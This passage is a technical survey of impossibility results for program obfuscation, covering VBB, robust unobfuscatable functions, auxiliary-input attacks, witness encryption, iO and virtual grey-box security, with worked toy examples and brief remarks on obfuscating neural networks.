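The attacker must be able to get fresh encryptions from $D$, but must not be able to choose the random string for each one, because the simulator could then choose it too and decrypt the bits of $\alpha$. Suppose the simulator holds $(r, f_K(r) \oplus b)$, an encryption of a bit $b$ of $\alpha$. It could ask $D$ to XOR that bit with itself, which always gives 0, and to encrypt the result using the same $r$. $D$ would return $(r, f_K(r))$, and comparing the two encryptions would reveal $b$.

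Barak and colleagues avoid this with what they call an invoker-randomizable pseudorandom function. It takes a query $x$ and a string $r$ supplied by whoever makes the query, and $D$ uses the function's output as the randomness for the encryption. If $r$ is uniformly random, so is the output, for every $x$. To anyone without the key, the outputs look random however they choose $r$, so they can't use $r$ to make $D$ encrypt with a particular string as its randomness.

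Such a function is easy to build from a pseudorandom permutation, which is a keyed shuffling of all $n$-bit strings that looks random to anyone without the key. Let $g_{K'}$ be an ordinary pseudorandom function and $p_S$ the permutation with key $S$. Then define

$$f_{K'}(x, r) = p_{g_{K'}(x)}(r).$$

The query determines which shuffling to use, and $D$ applies it to $r$. A shuffling sends different strings to different strings, so if every $r$ is equally likely, every output is too. An attacker who picks $r$ uniformly at random gets back a fresh encryption and can use it in the next query.

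This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. An earlier step removed this assumption by building a one-way function from the obfuscator itself, but it required the obfuscated program to be exactly correct. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues show in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that an efficient VBB obfuscator still gives a one-way function if it produces an exactly equivalent program with all but negligible probability. Together with the theorem of Barak and colleagues, this rules out such obfuscators without any assumption.

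The theorem is much weaker at higher error rates. With a million gates, the bound on the attack's probability of failure reaches 1 when $\varepsilon$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for larger $\varepsilon$. It covers an obfuscator that errs once in a billion times, but not the one that gets one answer in a thousand wrong.

### Errors on a fixed set of inputs

Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible under a more permissive definition. This definition requires the obfuscated program to agree with the original only on most inputs drawn from a particular distribution, such as the uniform one, where every input is equally likely. The program may be wrong on the same inputs every time, as a quantized network can be.

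The 2001 family can be obfuscated under this definition. An obfuscator could replace both its $C$ part and the part that contains the secret $\gamma$ with programs that always output zeros. The result would be wrong on only two inputs, but it would no longer contain $\gamma$, so no attack could recover $\gamma$ from it. A family that resists approximate obfuscation therefore can't keep its secret at just one or two special inputs.

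*On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) constructs families of functions that resist obfuscation even when the obfuscated program may make mistakes, called robust unobfuscatable functions. The construction assumes that trapdoor permutations exist, which are permutations that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key. RSA is the best-known candidate.

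*On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, 2015) uses these families to rule out obfuscation in an idealized model. It states that anyone who has code that agrees with a member of the family on a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of inputs, for any non-negligible $\varepsilon$, can efficiently recover the member's entire key, while query access reveals nothing about the key.

The impossibility result also covers obfuscators that are accurate only on average. Suppose an obfuscator's programs agree with the originals on 51% of inputs, averaged over its random choices. Canetti and colleagues' bound implies that at least one in 200 of those programs agrees with its original on at least 50.5% of inputs, and an attacker can recover the key from each program that does. VBB security allows only a negligible chance of key recovery.

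One half is a natural limit because below it the obfuscated program no longer determines which function it came from. For any two members of the family, $F_1$ and $F_2$, a program can behave like $F_1$ on inputs starting with 0 and like $F_2$ on inputs starting with 1. It agrees with each of them on at least half of all inputs, so no attack could recover a single correct key from it, because both keys are equally good answers. If a yes-or-no function outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs, a program that always outputs 0 is right half of the time and hides everything about the function.

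Bitansky and Paneth also prove impossibility for programs that never give a wrong answer but may refuse to answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it holds even if the program refuses with probability close to 1. This doesn't conflict with the limit of one half, which applies to wrong answers and arises because half of the answers from the program that mixes $F_1$ and $F_2$ may be wrong for each function. If a program answers 1% of the time and is always right when it does, an attacker who can ask the same question in many random forms will need about 100 attempts to get a correct answer.

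### Spreading the secret over every input

Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions*, describe Bitansky and Paneth's construction as a version of the 2001 one in which random queries can replace specific ones. Every output in their construction also includes a verification key, which the attacker needs to extract the secret. Yang and colleagues wanted outputs that look completely random, which a key would prevent, so they built a related family without one. Their version shows fairly simply how a secret can be spread over all inputs.

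Each member has a pseudorandom function $F$, two random strings $\alpha$ and $\beta$, keys for fully homomorphic encryption, and a secret $s$ for the attacker to recover. An input consists of a mode from 0 to 3, a string $x$ and a ciphertext $c$.

| Mode | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | an encryption of $\alpha$ |
| 1 | $F(x, c)$ |
| 2 | $F(x \oplus \alpha,\, c) \oplus \beta$ |
| 3 | $F(x \oplus m \oplus \beta,\, c) \oplus s$, where $m$ is the decryption of $c$ |

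In the 2001 construction, the program mapped $\alpha$ to $\beta$ at a single input. Here, with $c$ fixed, XORing mode 1's output at any $x$ with mode 2's output at $x \oplus \alpha$ gives $\beta$. Suppose that $\alpha = 101$, $\beta = 110$ and $x = 011$, and that $F$ gives 100 at $x$. Mode 1 outputs 100. The matching input for mode 2 is $011 \oplus 101 = 110$. Mode 2 XORs this with $\alpha$ to recover 011, and outputs $100 \oplus 110 = 010$. XORing the two outputs gives $100 \oplus 010 = 110$, which is $\beta$.

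An attacker who has the code recovers $s$ as follows:

1. Query mode 0 on a random input to get an encryption of $\alpha$.
2. Pick a random $x$ and $c$, and carry out the comparison above. The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$, so it runs the mode 2 code on the encrypted value of $x \oplus \alpha$. The result is an encryption of $\beta$.
3. Pick a random string $\delta$ and turn the encryption of $\beta$ into a fresh encryption of $\beta \oplus \delta$. Call this $c^*$.
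4. Pick a new random $x$ and query mode 3 on $(x, c^*)$. The two copies of $\beta$ cancel, so the output is $F(x \oplus \delta, c^*) \oplus s$.
5. Query mode 1 on $(x \oplus \delta, c^*)$ to get $F(x \oplus \delta, c^*)$. XOR this with the previous output to get $s$.

Only the second step needs the code, since nobody can run a program on encrypted data through query access alone. Someone limited to queries sees values of $F$ that look unrelated unless two queries use $F$ at the same point. If they make $2^{40}$ queries, split evenly between modes 1 and 2, $2^{78}$ pairs might match. With a 128-bit $\alpha$, the chance that any pair matches is at most $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$.

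Each input the attacker gives the program, including the ciphertext $c^*$, looks uniformly random on its own, so an obfuscator can't defeat the attack by corrupting a few chosen inputs. If the program is wrong on a larger share of inputs, the attacker repeats each step many times and takes the majority result.

This works as long as the program is wrong on fewer than 1/8 of all inputs. Each comparison needs two correct answers, and each mode accounts for a quarter of the inputs, so if all the errors fall in modes 1 and 2, an overall error rate of 1/8 can spoil half of the comparisons between them. Yang and colleagues raise the limit to about 1/6 with a small change to the construction, still well below the 1/2 that Bitansky and Paneth reach.

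They also give a version that needs only one-way functions. It replaces homomorphic encryption with a fifth mode that combines encrypted bits, as $D$ does in the 2001 proof. To correct errors in this version, the attacker would have to nest majority votes gate after gate, and the number of queries would grow exponentially with the size of the circuit. This version therefore tolerates errors on only a negligible fraction of inputs.

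### Uses and limits

Unobfuscatable functions are useful in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the verifier runs on a smart card or a virtual machine, a cheating prover may be able to reset it and make it reuse the same coin tosses. *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*, by Bitansky and Paneth, gives a protocol in which the verifier picks an unobfuscatable function and lets the prover learn its value on an input of the prover's choice. The prover must then show that either the statement is true or the prover knows the function's key. A cheating prover who resets the verifier can make more queries to the function, but these don't reveal the key. The proof that the protocol leaks nothing uses a simulator that has the verifier's code, so the simulator can extract the key and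 complete the protocol without knowing why the statement is true. With robust families of these functions, Bitansky and Paneth could base protocols of this kind on one-way functions alone.

The theorem measures agreement over uniformly random inputs, which limits how far it applies to neural networks. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible prompt, so a program could match a language model on nearly everything people type and still disagree with it on most random strings. The theorem would not apply to such a program.

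The more basic limitation is that these theorems concern families built to contain a recoverable secret. They rule out an approximate obfuscator that works for every function, but they don't show that any particular natural function is impossible to obfuscate approximately. Learnable functions are still trivial to obfuscate, because if an efficient algorithm can learn to approximate a function from queries, the program it learns is an approximate obfuscation.

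Distillation can produce an approximate VBB obfuscation of a network. By the definition of VBB security, a new network qualifies if it is trained only on the original's answers and its starting weights and training prompts don't depend on the original's weights. Its accuracy depends on how well the training works. The owner may gain little, since anyone else with the same query access could train a similar copy.

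## Are ordinary functions affected, or only contrived ones?

A software company could fairly object that the functions in these proofs exist only to leak a secret and are nothing like what it sells. Barak and colleagues answered part of this objection by building secure signature schemes and ciphers that also cannot be obfuscated. Later researchers showed that no obfuscator can protect a very broad class of ordinary cryptographic functions if the attacker may also hold other information. How much this result matters depends largely on the fact that their proofs use an unusual kind of information.

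### Secure schemes that give away their keys

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. Barak and colleagues start from any secure scheme whose signing algorithm tosses no coins, and attach a random member $C$ of their unobfuscatable family to it. Let $SK$ be the signing key, and let $\pi(C)$ be a secret of $C$ that is as long as $SK$, such as $\gamma$ in the earlier construction. The new signature on a message $m$ has three parts:

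$$S'(m) = \bigl(S_{SK}(m),\; C(m),\; SK \oplus \pi(C)\bigr).$$

The first part is the old signature, the only part that anyone checks. The third part is the same for every message. If $SK$ is 1011 and $\pi(C)$ is 0110, the third part is 1101.

Anyone who has a program that computes $S'$, however scrambled, can turn it into a program that computes $C$ by ignoring the first and third parts of its output. The attack on the unobfuscatable family then recovers the source code of $C$, and therefore the secret 0110. XORing this secret with 1101 gives the signing key, 1011.

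Someone who can only request signatures can't do this. They see ordinary signatures, answers from $C$, and one fixed string that looks random, because $\pi(C)$ looks random to anyone without code for $C$. If they could forge a signature, the original scheme would be insecure too. An attacker on the original scheme could pick a $C$, make up a random string for the third part, and attach $C$'s answers and the string to genuine signatures. The forger couldn't tell the result from signatures in the new scheme, and the first part of the forgery would be valid in the original scheme.

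Barak and colleagues do the same for pseudorandom functions, message authentication codes (short tags that let two people who share a key detect tampering), and private-key ciphers. They construct the pseudorandom function by replacing the original family's zero outputs with pseudorandom values. Ciphers need more care because secure encryption must be randomized. The new ciphertext contains the ordinary ciphertext, the output of a randomized member of the family on the message, and the key XORed with $\gamma$. The second part could reveal the message, but only for a negligible fraction of messages, and which ones they are depends on the secret key.

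These schemes meet the standard definitions of security, so any method meant to work for every secure cipher has to work for them. Diffie and Hellman's plan to publish an obfuscated private-key encryption program therefore can't work for every secure cipher. This conclusion doesn't depend on the VBB definition. No obfuscator can meet any definition strong enough to turn every secure private-key cipher into a public-key one.

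The same technique undermines a common shortcut in designing signatures. In a Fiat–Shamir signature, the signer commits to a value, applies a public function to it to get a challenge, and answers the challenge using the signing key. Anyone who knew the challenge in advance could make up a matching commitment and answer without the key. Security analyses often treat the public function as perfectly random, and an obfuscated pseudorandom function would seem an ideal substitute for a random one. Barak and colleagues describe a rigged pseudorandom function that returns a predetermined challenge for one particular commitment, and anyone with the function's key can work out both. They then make the function unobfuscatable, so that it still looks random to anyone who only queries it, but any program that computes it reveals the key. Publishing such a program therefore allows forgeries.

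These results rule out general methods of obfuscation, but not methods for particular schemes. Some private-key ciphers have encryption programs that their owners can safely publish, because every public-key cipher can also serve as a private-key cipher. The 2001 paper doesn't show that a standard cipher, designed without a trapdoor of this kind, is impossible to obfuscate.

### What else the attacker may know

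In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai studied ordinary functions but gave the attacker extra information, which they call auxiliary input. They argue that an attacker will have some in any use of obfuscation they can imagine.

In one of their examples, Alice wants her assistant Bob to read only her encrypted mail about travel. She writes a program that decrypts a message with her secret key and outputs the result only if it starts with "subject:travel", and gives Bob an obfuscated copy. Later she gives him a similar program for mail about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, and Bob can study them together, so the travel program has to stay secure against someone who holds the recruiting program. The recruiting program is called dependent auxiliary input because it gives Bob extra information that depends on the secret inside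 the program under attack.

In another example, Bob works for both Alice and Carol. Alice gives him an obfuscated program that signs documents on personal matters in her name, and Carol gives him one that signs documents on student affairs in hers. Their keys are unrelated, so Alice's program is independent auxiliary input with respect to Carol's.

The definition of security changes only slightly. Both the attacker $A$ and the simulator $S$ now receive the auxiliary input $z$, and $A$ tries to work out a yes-or-no fact $\pi(C, z)$ about the program and the auxiliary input together:

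$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C), z) = \pi(C, z)] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{n}, z) = \pi(C, z)]\bigr| \le \alpha(n).$$

Here $n$ is the input length of $C$. In the dependent version, this must hold for every $C$ and every $z$, even a $z$ that depends on $C$. In the independent version, $z is fixed first and $C$ is then drawn at random from its class, as when someone generates a fresh key. The independent version is a weaker requirement, so proving it impossible is a stronger result.

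### Functions that look more random than they are

Goldwasser and Kalai's results apply to functions with high pseudo-entropy. One example is a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key and one-bit outputs. Its outputs on a million inputs can form at most $2^{128}$ different lists, one for each key. But no efficient observer can tell such a list from a million coin tosses, which have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible outcomes. The list therefore appears to contain a million bits of randomness, although it contains at most 128.

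A class of functions has pseudo-entropy at least $p$ if there is a polynomial-size set $I$ of inputs on which the outputs of a random function from the class can be replaced without any efficient algorithm with query access detecting the change. The replacement outputs must be drawn as a list from some distribution in which no single list has probability above $2^{-p}$. The pseudo-entropy is super-polynomial if a suitable set exists for every polynomial $p$.

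Every family of pseudorandom functions qualifies. Goldwasser and Kalai show that all secure encryption algorithms and all secure signature algorithms that toss coins also qualify, provided that the coin tosses come from a secret pseudorandom function applied to the message. Each such signature contains at least one bit of apparent randomness, so signatures on $t$ different messages contain at least $t$ bits. Software often generates its randomness pseudorandomly, so this result covers a good deal of real cryptography.

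Other functions have almost no pseudo-entropy. A password checker outputs 0 on almost every input, so anyone would notice if random bits replaced those zeros. (Any obfuscator for password checkers also stays secure with independent auxiliary input.) Even a function with unpredictable outputs can have no pseudo-entropy if people can check whether an output is correct. A trained model has high pseudo-entropy only if random bits could replace its outputs on some set of inputs without anyone noticing.

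An obfuscated program is a short description of the function's outputs on $I$. Someone with only query access can collect the same outputs one by one, but high pseudo-entropy prevents them from compressing the list into a short program. Truly random lists have no short description, so an efficient method that found one for the real list would distinguish it from a random list. Goldwasser and Kalai turn this difference into a single bit that can be learned from the code but not from queries.

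### Programs that demand a solution

The result on independent auxiliary input concerns filter functions. A filter function takes an input $x$, which describes a puzzle, and a proposed solution $w$. The function outputs $C(x)$ if $w$ solves the puzzle and an error symbol otherwise.

In Goldwasser and Kalai's example, an authority issues signed certificates to people who can prove who they are. A user's public identity is a pair of numbers $(N, y)$, and only that user knows a square root of $y$ modulo $N$. With unrealistically small numbers, the identity could be $(77, 23)$ and the root 10, since $10^2 = 100$ leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The authority's program signs $(77, 23)$ only for someone who also submits 10.

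The theorem applies when the puzzles are NP-complete, meaning that any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check can be translated into one of them. In that case, no obfuscator can protect filter functions against attackers with independent auxiliary input. The logic puzzle 3-SAT is NP-complete, but finding square roots modulo $N$ is not known to be, so the theorem may not cover the certificate program, though the program illustrates the idea. The underlying function $C$ must also have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, and its output on each input must be hard to predict from its outputs on other inputs. Pseudorandom functions have both properties. The proof needs no further unproved assumption, such as the existence of a special kind of encryption.

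The proof assumes that an obfuscator $O$ works for all such filter functions and derives a contradiction. The auxiliary input is a second obfuscated filter program, built around an independent random function $K$. One possible puzzle is to find a short program that produces the first program's outputs on the set $I$. The first obfuscated program is itself a solution, so anyone who holds it can submit it to the second program and get the value of $K$ at this puzzle. Someone with only query access to the first program can write the puzzle down but can't solve it, so the second program doesn't give them the value. They can't extract the value from the second program's code either, because $O$ is assumed to protect that code.

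For dependent auxiliary input, the 2005 result covers far more functions but has the form of an either-or. It involves point-filter functions. Each contains a public puzzle and a single secret bit, and it reveals the bit to anyone who submits a solution. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that at least one of these statements is true:

- No obfuscator can protect point-filter functions for NP-complete puzzles.
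- No obfuscator can protect any class of functions with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

A separate proof reaches the same either-or conclusion about the decryption algorithm of every secure encryption scheme. Either way, some fairly natural class of programs cannot be obfuscated, but in 2005 nobody knew which class.

### Encrypting a bit to a puzzle

*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, by Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), largely settles which functions are affected. The proof replaces the obfuscated point-filter function with witness encryption, which encrypts a message to a puzzle instead of a key, so anyone who knows a solution can decrypt it. If the puzzle has no solution, no efficient attacker can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. The definition doesn't guarantee secrecy when a solution exists but nobody has found it, and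 the proof has to work around this.

Suppose that $C$ is a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs and that its obfuscated version is a program of at most a million bits. The auxiliary input is made as follows:

1. Choose a set $I$ of 1,000,128 inputs and query $C$ on all of them. Call the list of outputs $x$.
2. Form the puzzle "find a program of at most a million bits that outputs $x$ on $I$".
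3. Choose a random bit $b$ and encrypt it to this puzzle. The ciphertext is the auxiliary input.

The attacker holds $O(C)$, which is a solution, so the attacker can decrypt $b$ without understanding how $O(C)$ works. The simulator can query $C$ on $I$ and get the same list, but a table of 1,000,128 bits is too long to count as a solution.

The proof must also rule out any cleverer way for the simulator to find $b$. Witness encryption is guaranteed to hide $b$ only when the puzzle has no solution, and this puzzle has one. Bitansky and colleagues therefore consider a puzzle built from 1,000,128 coin tosses instead of the outputs of $C$ on $I$. There are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs of the permitted size, and each matches the coin tosses with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}128}$, so the chance that any of them is a solution is only about $2^{-128}$. If none is, witness encryption hides $b$,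 and the simulator can only guess.

If the simulator did noticeably better with the real outputs than with coin tosses, an algorithm with query access could use it to tell the two apart. The algorithm would build the puzzle, encrypt a bit it chose, run the simulator, and check whether the answer was right. Pseudo-entropy rules out any such test, so the simulator does no noticeably better than guessing with the real outputs either, while the attacker is right almost every time.

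The argument works for every class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, because the set $I$ can always be chosen to suit the size of the obfuscated program. It also works if the obfuscator has unlimited time. The bit $b$ need not be random. Whoever makes the auxiliary input can encrypt any fact about $C$ that queries don't reveal, such as the first bit of its key. Everyone who holds the obfuscated program will then learn it.

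### Auxiliary input fixed in advance

That ciphertext depends on the outputs of $C$, so someone has to make it after choosing $C$. For independent auxiliary input, Bitansky and colleagues replace the ciphertext with an indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) of a program $K_s$. This program takes the text of another program as input, runs it on every element of $I$, applies a pseudorandom function $G_s$ to the list of results, and outputs one bit. The obfuscated $K_s$ is the auxiliary input, and it is the same whichever $C$ is chosen later.

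An attacker runs this program on the text of $O(C)$ and gets the bit $G_s(C(I))$, where $C(I)$ is the list of outputs of $C$ on $I$. A simulator can collect the list with queries, but $K_s$ accepts only short programs. Like $D$ in the 2001 proof, $K_s$ tests other programs by running them. $D$ had to be part of the function that the obfuscator failed to protect, but $K_s$ comes from outside, so the function itself can be ordinary.

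The proof that the simulator can't find the bit uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The key of such a function can be altered so that it still computes the function everywhere except at one chosen point. The value at that point then looks like a coin toss, even to someone who holds the altered key. The classic construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has this property. The proof has two steps, each of which changes what the simulator sees.

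First, random values $Y$ replace the outputs of $C$ on $I$. By the definition of pseudo-entropy, this does not noticeably change how often the simulator succeeds. The simulator must now find $G_s(Y)$.

Second, a version of $K_s$ with its key punctured at $Y$ replaces the original. The two versions would differ only on a short program that outputs $Y$, and almost certainly no such program exists, so they compute the same function. Once the shorter version is padded to the length of the other, iO guarantees that the simulator can't tell their obfuscations apart. But the punctured key contains no information about $G_s(Y)$ that an efficient algorithm could use, so the simulator must be guessing.

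Surprisingly, iO helps to prove VBB obfuscation impossible, though it is usually seen as the promising alternative. It is useful here because it can hide the value of $G_s$ at a point that no permitted input reaches, while leaving a program that anyone can run.

### One simulator for every attacker

Independent auxiliary input makes the original definition stricter, even though the input is fixed before $C$ is chosen and could be written into the attacker's code. Goldwasser and Kalai explain that this is because the original definition lets the simulator depend on the attacker. If a particular obfuscation of $K_s$ is written into the attacker's code, the matching simulator may have the key $s$ written into its own code, even though nobody could efficiently extract $s$ from the attacker. That simulator can query $C$ on $I$ and compute $G_s(C(I))$ directly. This satisfies the original definition,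 which requires only that a simulator exist, even if nobody can find it.

Bitansky and colleagues point out a weakness in the original definition. It does not rule out an obfuscator that people can break in practice without their attack yielding an algorithm that breaks the assumptions behind the obfuscator's security. They consider a stricter definition with a universal simulator, a single efficient algorithm that, given any attacker's code, must match that attacker. Every successful attack on the obfuscated program then translates into an explicit attack that uses only queries.

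This stricter definition is provably equivalent to security with auxiliary input. If a universal simulator exists, it can simulate an attacker with auxiliary input $z$ when given the attacker's code with $z$ written into it. Conversely, security with auxiliary input guarantees a simulator for the attacker that runs its auxiliary input as a program on the obfuscated code. That simulator must work for every auxiliary input, and the auxiliary input can be the code of any attacker, so the simulator is universal.

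Dependent auxiliary input corresponds to a universal simulator that must work for every function in the class, and independent auxiliary input corresponds to one that must work for a randomly chosen function. So if witness encryption exists, no class with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has a VBB obfuscator with a universal simulator that works for every function. If iO exists for the programs used in the proof, no such class has a VBB obfuscator even with a universal simulator that only has to work for a randomly chosen function.

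### Is the auxiliary input contrived too?

A critic could say that these results only replace a contrived function with a contrived auxiliary input. Nobody has a reason to publish a hidden bit that can be recovered only with a short program for a particular cipher, or a program that runs other programs on a million chosen inputs and outputs one scrambled bit.

These attacks also don't give a stranger who downloads an obfuscated cipher a way to extract its key, because both need a third party who prepares the auxiliary input and keeps its secret. In the witness-encryption proof, the auxiliary input contains the secret from the start, so the ciphertext can reveal a bit of the cipher's key only if someone who already knew that bit put it there. In the iO proof, the attacker learns $G_s(C(I))$, which anyone who knows $s$ can compute from queries alone. Whoever makes the auxiliary program knows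 $s$, so an attacker would gain nothing by making it themselves.

This objection also applies to the universal-simulator version. It doesn't include auxiliary input, but the attackers that defeat it have the same ciphertext or program hardcoded.

The main reply is that people want to use obfuscated programs as parts of larger systems. Bitansky and colleagues give the example of a zero-knowledge protocol in which the prover sends the verifier an obfuscated program. To show that the verifier learns nothing improper, a designer would treat the verifier as an attacker on the obfuscation and use the simulator that VBB security provides. But the verifier has also seen the statement being proved and the prover's other messages. The argument therefore requires a simulator that works even when the attacker has this extra information, and a definition without auxiliary input doesn't guarantee one.

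The definition of zero-knowledge proofs changed in the same way. Goldwasser and Kalai recall that without auxiliary input in the definition, nobody could show that running a protocol several times in a row was safe, because what the verifier saw in earlier runs is auxiliary input. Researchers now routinely include it. Some troublesome auxiliary input is also less exotic than the critic suggests. In the 2005 proof for filter functions, it is another obfuscated filter program with an unrelated key, much like the second program that Bob holds, although the puzzles must be specially chosen for the proof to work.

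This reply shows that VBB security can't serve as an all-purpose guarantee. Under the assumptions, no obfuscated pseudorandom function is safe to combine with arbitrary other components, so a designer has to examine what else the attacker will have. The reply doesn't show that obfuscating an ordinary cipher fails in ordinary use. A definition that allows only restricted kinds of auxiliary input might still be achievable. It might also be possible to obfuscate a particular standard cipher under the 2001 definition, which allows no auxiliary input. The 2005 and 2014 theorems don't exclude either possibility.

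### How safe the assumptions are

In 2014 the case for iO rested on a candidate construction published the year before and on the lack of any proof that iO was impossible. The case has been much stronger since 2020, when Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build iO from a few assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Such constructions are slow, but the impossibility theorems require only that a polynomial-time construction exists.

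Witness encryption is at least as safe an assumption as iO, because iO can be used to build it. One can encrypt a bit to a puzzle by obfuscating a program that outputs the bit only when given a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the program containing 0 and the program containing 1 both reject every input. They therefore compute the same function, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable, which is all that witness encryption's security requires.

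If iO turned out to be impossible for the programs $K_s$ and their punctured versions, no efficient VBB obfuscator could protect those programs either, because VBB security implies iO.

Some proposed constructions of both tools rely on lattice problems. Anthropic's unreleased models have found a new theoretical attack on such problems, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026). Breaking one construction would not prove iO impossible, but it would leave fewer reasons to believe iO exists.

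The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they do not by themselves undermine iO or witness encryption either. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), their running time has an exponent of $n^{1-o(1)}$. Even the stronger forms of the iO and witness encryption assumptions concern attackers limited to about $2^{n^{\delta}}$ steps for some small constant $\delta$, far fewer than these algorithms take.

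## Which weaker guarantees could still hold?

*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* describes two options after the 2001 theorem. Cryptographers can keep the VBB definition and apply it only to restricted classes of programs, or weaken the definition and try to satisfy it for all programs. VBB security fails when the attacker learns something that the simulator can't, so most weaker definitions make the simulator's task easier. An obfuscator may then satisfy the definition while revealing what the owner wanted to hide.

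### A simulator with unlimited time

Bitansky and Canetti (2014), in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation*, remove the limit on the simulator's computing time. The simulator may break any cipher and search through every possible key, but it may still make only polynomially many queries. They call this virtual grey-box (VGB) security. For every efficient attacker $A$ and every polynomial $p$, there must exist a simulator $S$ and a polynomial $q$ such that, for every circuit $C$ with a large enough input length $n$,

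$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C[q(n)]}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\bigr| \le \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

The notation $C[q(n)]$ means that $S$ can query $C$ at most $q(n)$ times. The simulator may depend on how large a gap the definition allows, so higher accuracy may require more queries.

Lifting the limit on queries as well gives a definition that Bitansky and Canetti prove equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). A simulator with no limits at all can query every input, write a circuit of the right size that computes the same function, obfuscate it and run the attacker on the result. Under iO the attacker behaves the same way on this obfuscation as on the real one. The three definitions therefore differ only in what they allow the simulator:

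| Guarantee | Simulator's time | Simulator's queries | Possible for all circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBB | polynomial | polynomial | no |
| VGB | unlimited | polynomial | unknown |
| iO | unlimited | unlimited | yes, under well-studied assumptions |

VBB security implies VGB security, which implies iO.

How much VGB protects depends on what someone with unlimited time could learn from a limited number of queries. Take a typical pseudorandom function with 128-bit keys and 128-bit outputs. The simulator queries two inputs and then tries all $2^{128}$ keys. A wrong key matches both answers with probability about $2^{-256}$, so almost certainly only the right key remains. Since the simulator can find the key, an obfuscated program can reveal it and still be VGB-secure. The VGB guarantee is therefore no use for publishing a private-key encryption program, which Bitansky and Canetti list among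 the tasks for which VGB seems too weak.

With a password checker, by contrast, each query tests only one password, and unlimited computing power doesn't make a query more informative. For single password checkers, VGB and VBB security are equivalent. Bitansky and Canetti conclude that VGB is most meaningful for functions that even a learner with unlimited time couldn't learn from polynomially many queries.

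### Is VGB itself impossible?

The argument with the programs $C$ and $D$ also rules out a VGB obfuscator that works for all Turing machines. Each query tests one guess at a random string, so the bound of $q/2^k$ on the simulator's success holds regardless of its computing time.

The proof for circuits fails if the simulator has unlimited time, because the proof hides $\alpha$ by encrypting it. Such a simulator can use $D$ to XOR an encrypted bit with itself. The result is an encryption of 0, which reveals one output bit of the pseudorandom function $f_K$. A few hundred such bits determine a 128-bit key $K$. The simulator can then decrypt $\alpha$, query $C$ on it and obtain everything the attacker learns.

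Bitansky and Canetti could not rule out VGB obfuscation for all circuits. In 2014, in *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits*, they and their colleagues still knew of no family of ordinary circuits that cannot be VGB-obfuscated. Goldwasser and Rothblum's *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* proves an impossibility result that covers VGB, but for circuits with gates that compute a perfectly random function, and no real circuit has such gates.

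But a guarantee may escape the impossibility proof only because it is weak. Bitansky and Canetti build a variant of the 2001 family in which every program also has a mode that outputs its secrets scrambled by a one-way permutation. Efficient simulators can't unscramble them, so the family still has no VBB obfuscator. Virtual grey-box (VGB) obfuscation allows simulators with unlimited time, which can unscramble the secrets, so a procedure that returns every program in the family unchanged counts as a VGB obfuscator.

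The theorems about auxiliary input don't carry over to VGB either, because Bitansky and Canetti show that giving the attacker auxiliary input makes VGB no harder to achieve. The witness-encryption attack of Bitansky and colleagues illustrates why. In that attack, the simulator had the list of outputs but couldn't open the ciphertext because it couldn't find a short program that produced the list. A VGB simulator has unlimited time, so it can try every short program until one works.

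### Many passwords at once

Virtual grey-box (VGB) obfuscation has a clear use when an attacker holds many obfuscated password checkers at once. Bitansky and Canetti note that if password checkers can be obfuscated at all, some obfuscators are secure for a single checker but fail for a large enough group.

A security proof for a group of checkers needs a simulator that can handle an attacker who adapts its guesses. The attacker can always test a list of guesses by running the checkers. For a single checker, it can recognize only polynomially many passwords, so the simulator can store the same list and query each entry. With several checkers, finding one password can lead the attacker to new guesses. For example, an attacker who finds that the first password is "winter1" may try "winter2" on the others. For $t$ checkers, the total number of guesses across all possible sequences of discoveries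 is about $n^{t}$, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That is polynomial for a fixed $t$ such as 3, so an efficient simulator can store all of them, and VBB security holds. If $t$ grows with $n$, there are too many to store, but a simulator with unlimited time can compute each new list when it needs it and still make only polynomially many queries.

This obfuscator comes from earlier work by Ran Canetti. To obfuscate a checker with password $x$, it picks a random element $r$ of a suitable group and publishes $r$ and $r^x$. Working modulo 23 with $r = 2$ and $x = 7$, the published numbers are 2 and 13, because $2^7 = 128$ leaves a remainder of 13. Anyone can test the guess 5 by computing $2^5 = 32$, which leaves 9 instead of 13, so the checker rejects it. Groups used in practice are far too large for anyone to try every exponent. Bitansky and Canetti prove VGB security for any polynomial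 number of these checkers under a strong variant of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is roughly that such pairs look random whenever the hidden exponents are hard to guess.

With many checkers one can build a digital locker, a program that returns a message $m$ when given the key $k$. For a 128-bit message, the owner obfuscates 129 checkers. One accepts $k$. Each of the others represents one bit of $m$, and accepts $k$ if the bit is 1 or a random string if it is 0. The attacker has all 129 at once, so the locker needs checkers that stay secure when seen together. Lockers can be used to build encryption that stays secure when the key is far from uniformly random, or when the message depends on the key.

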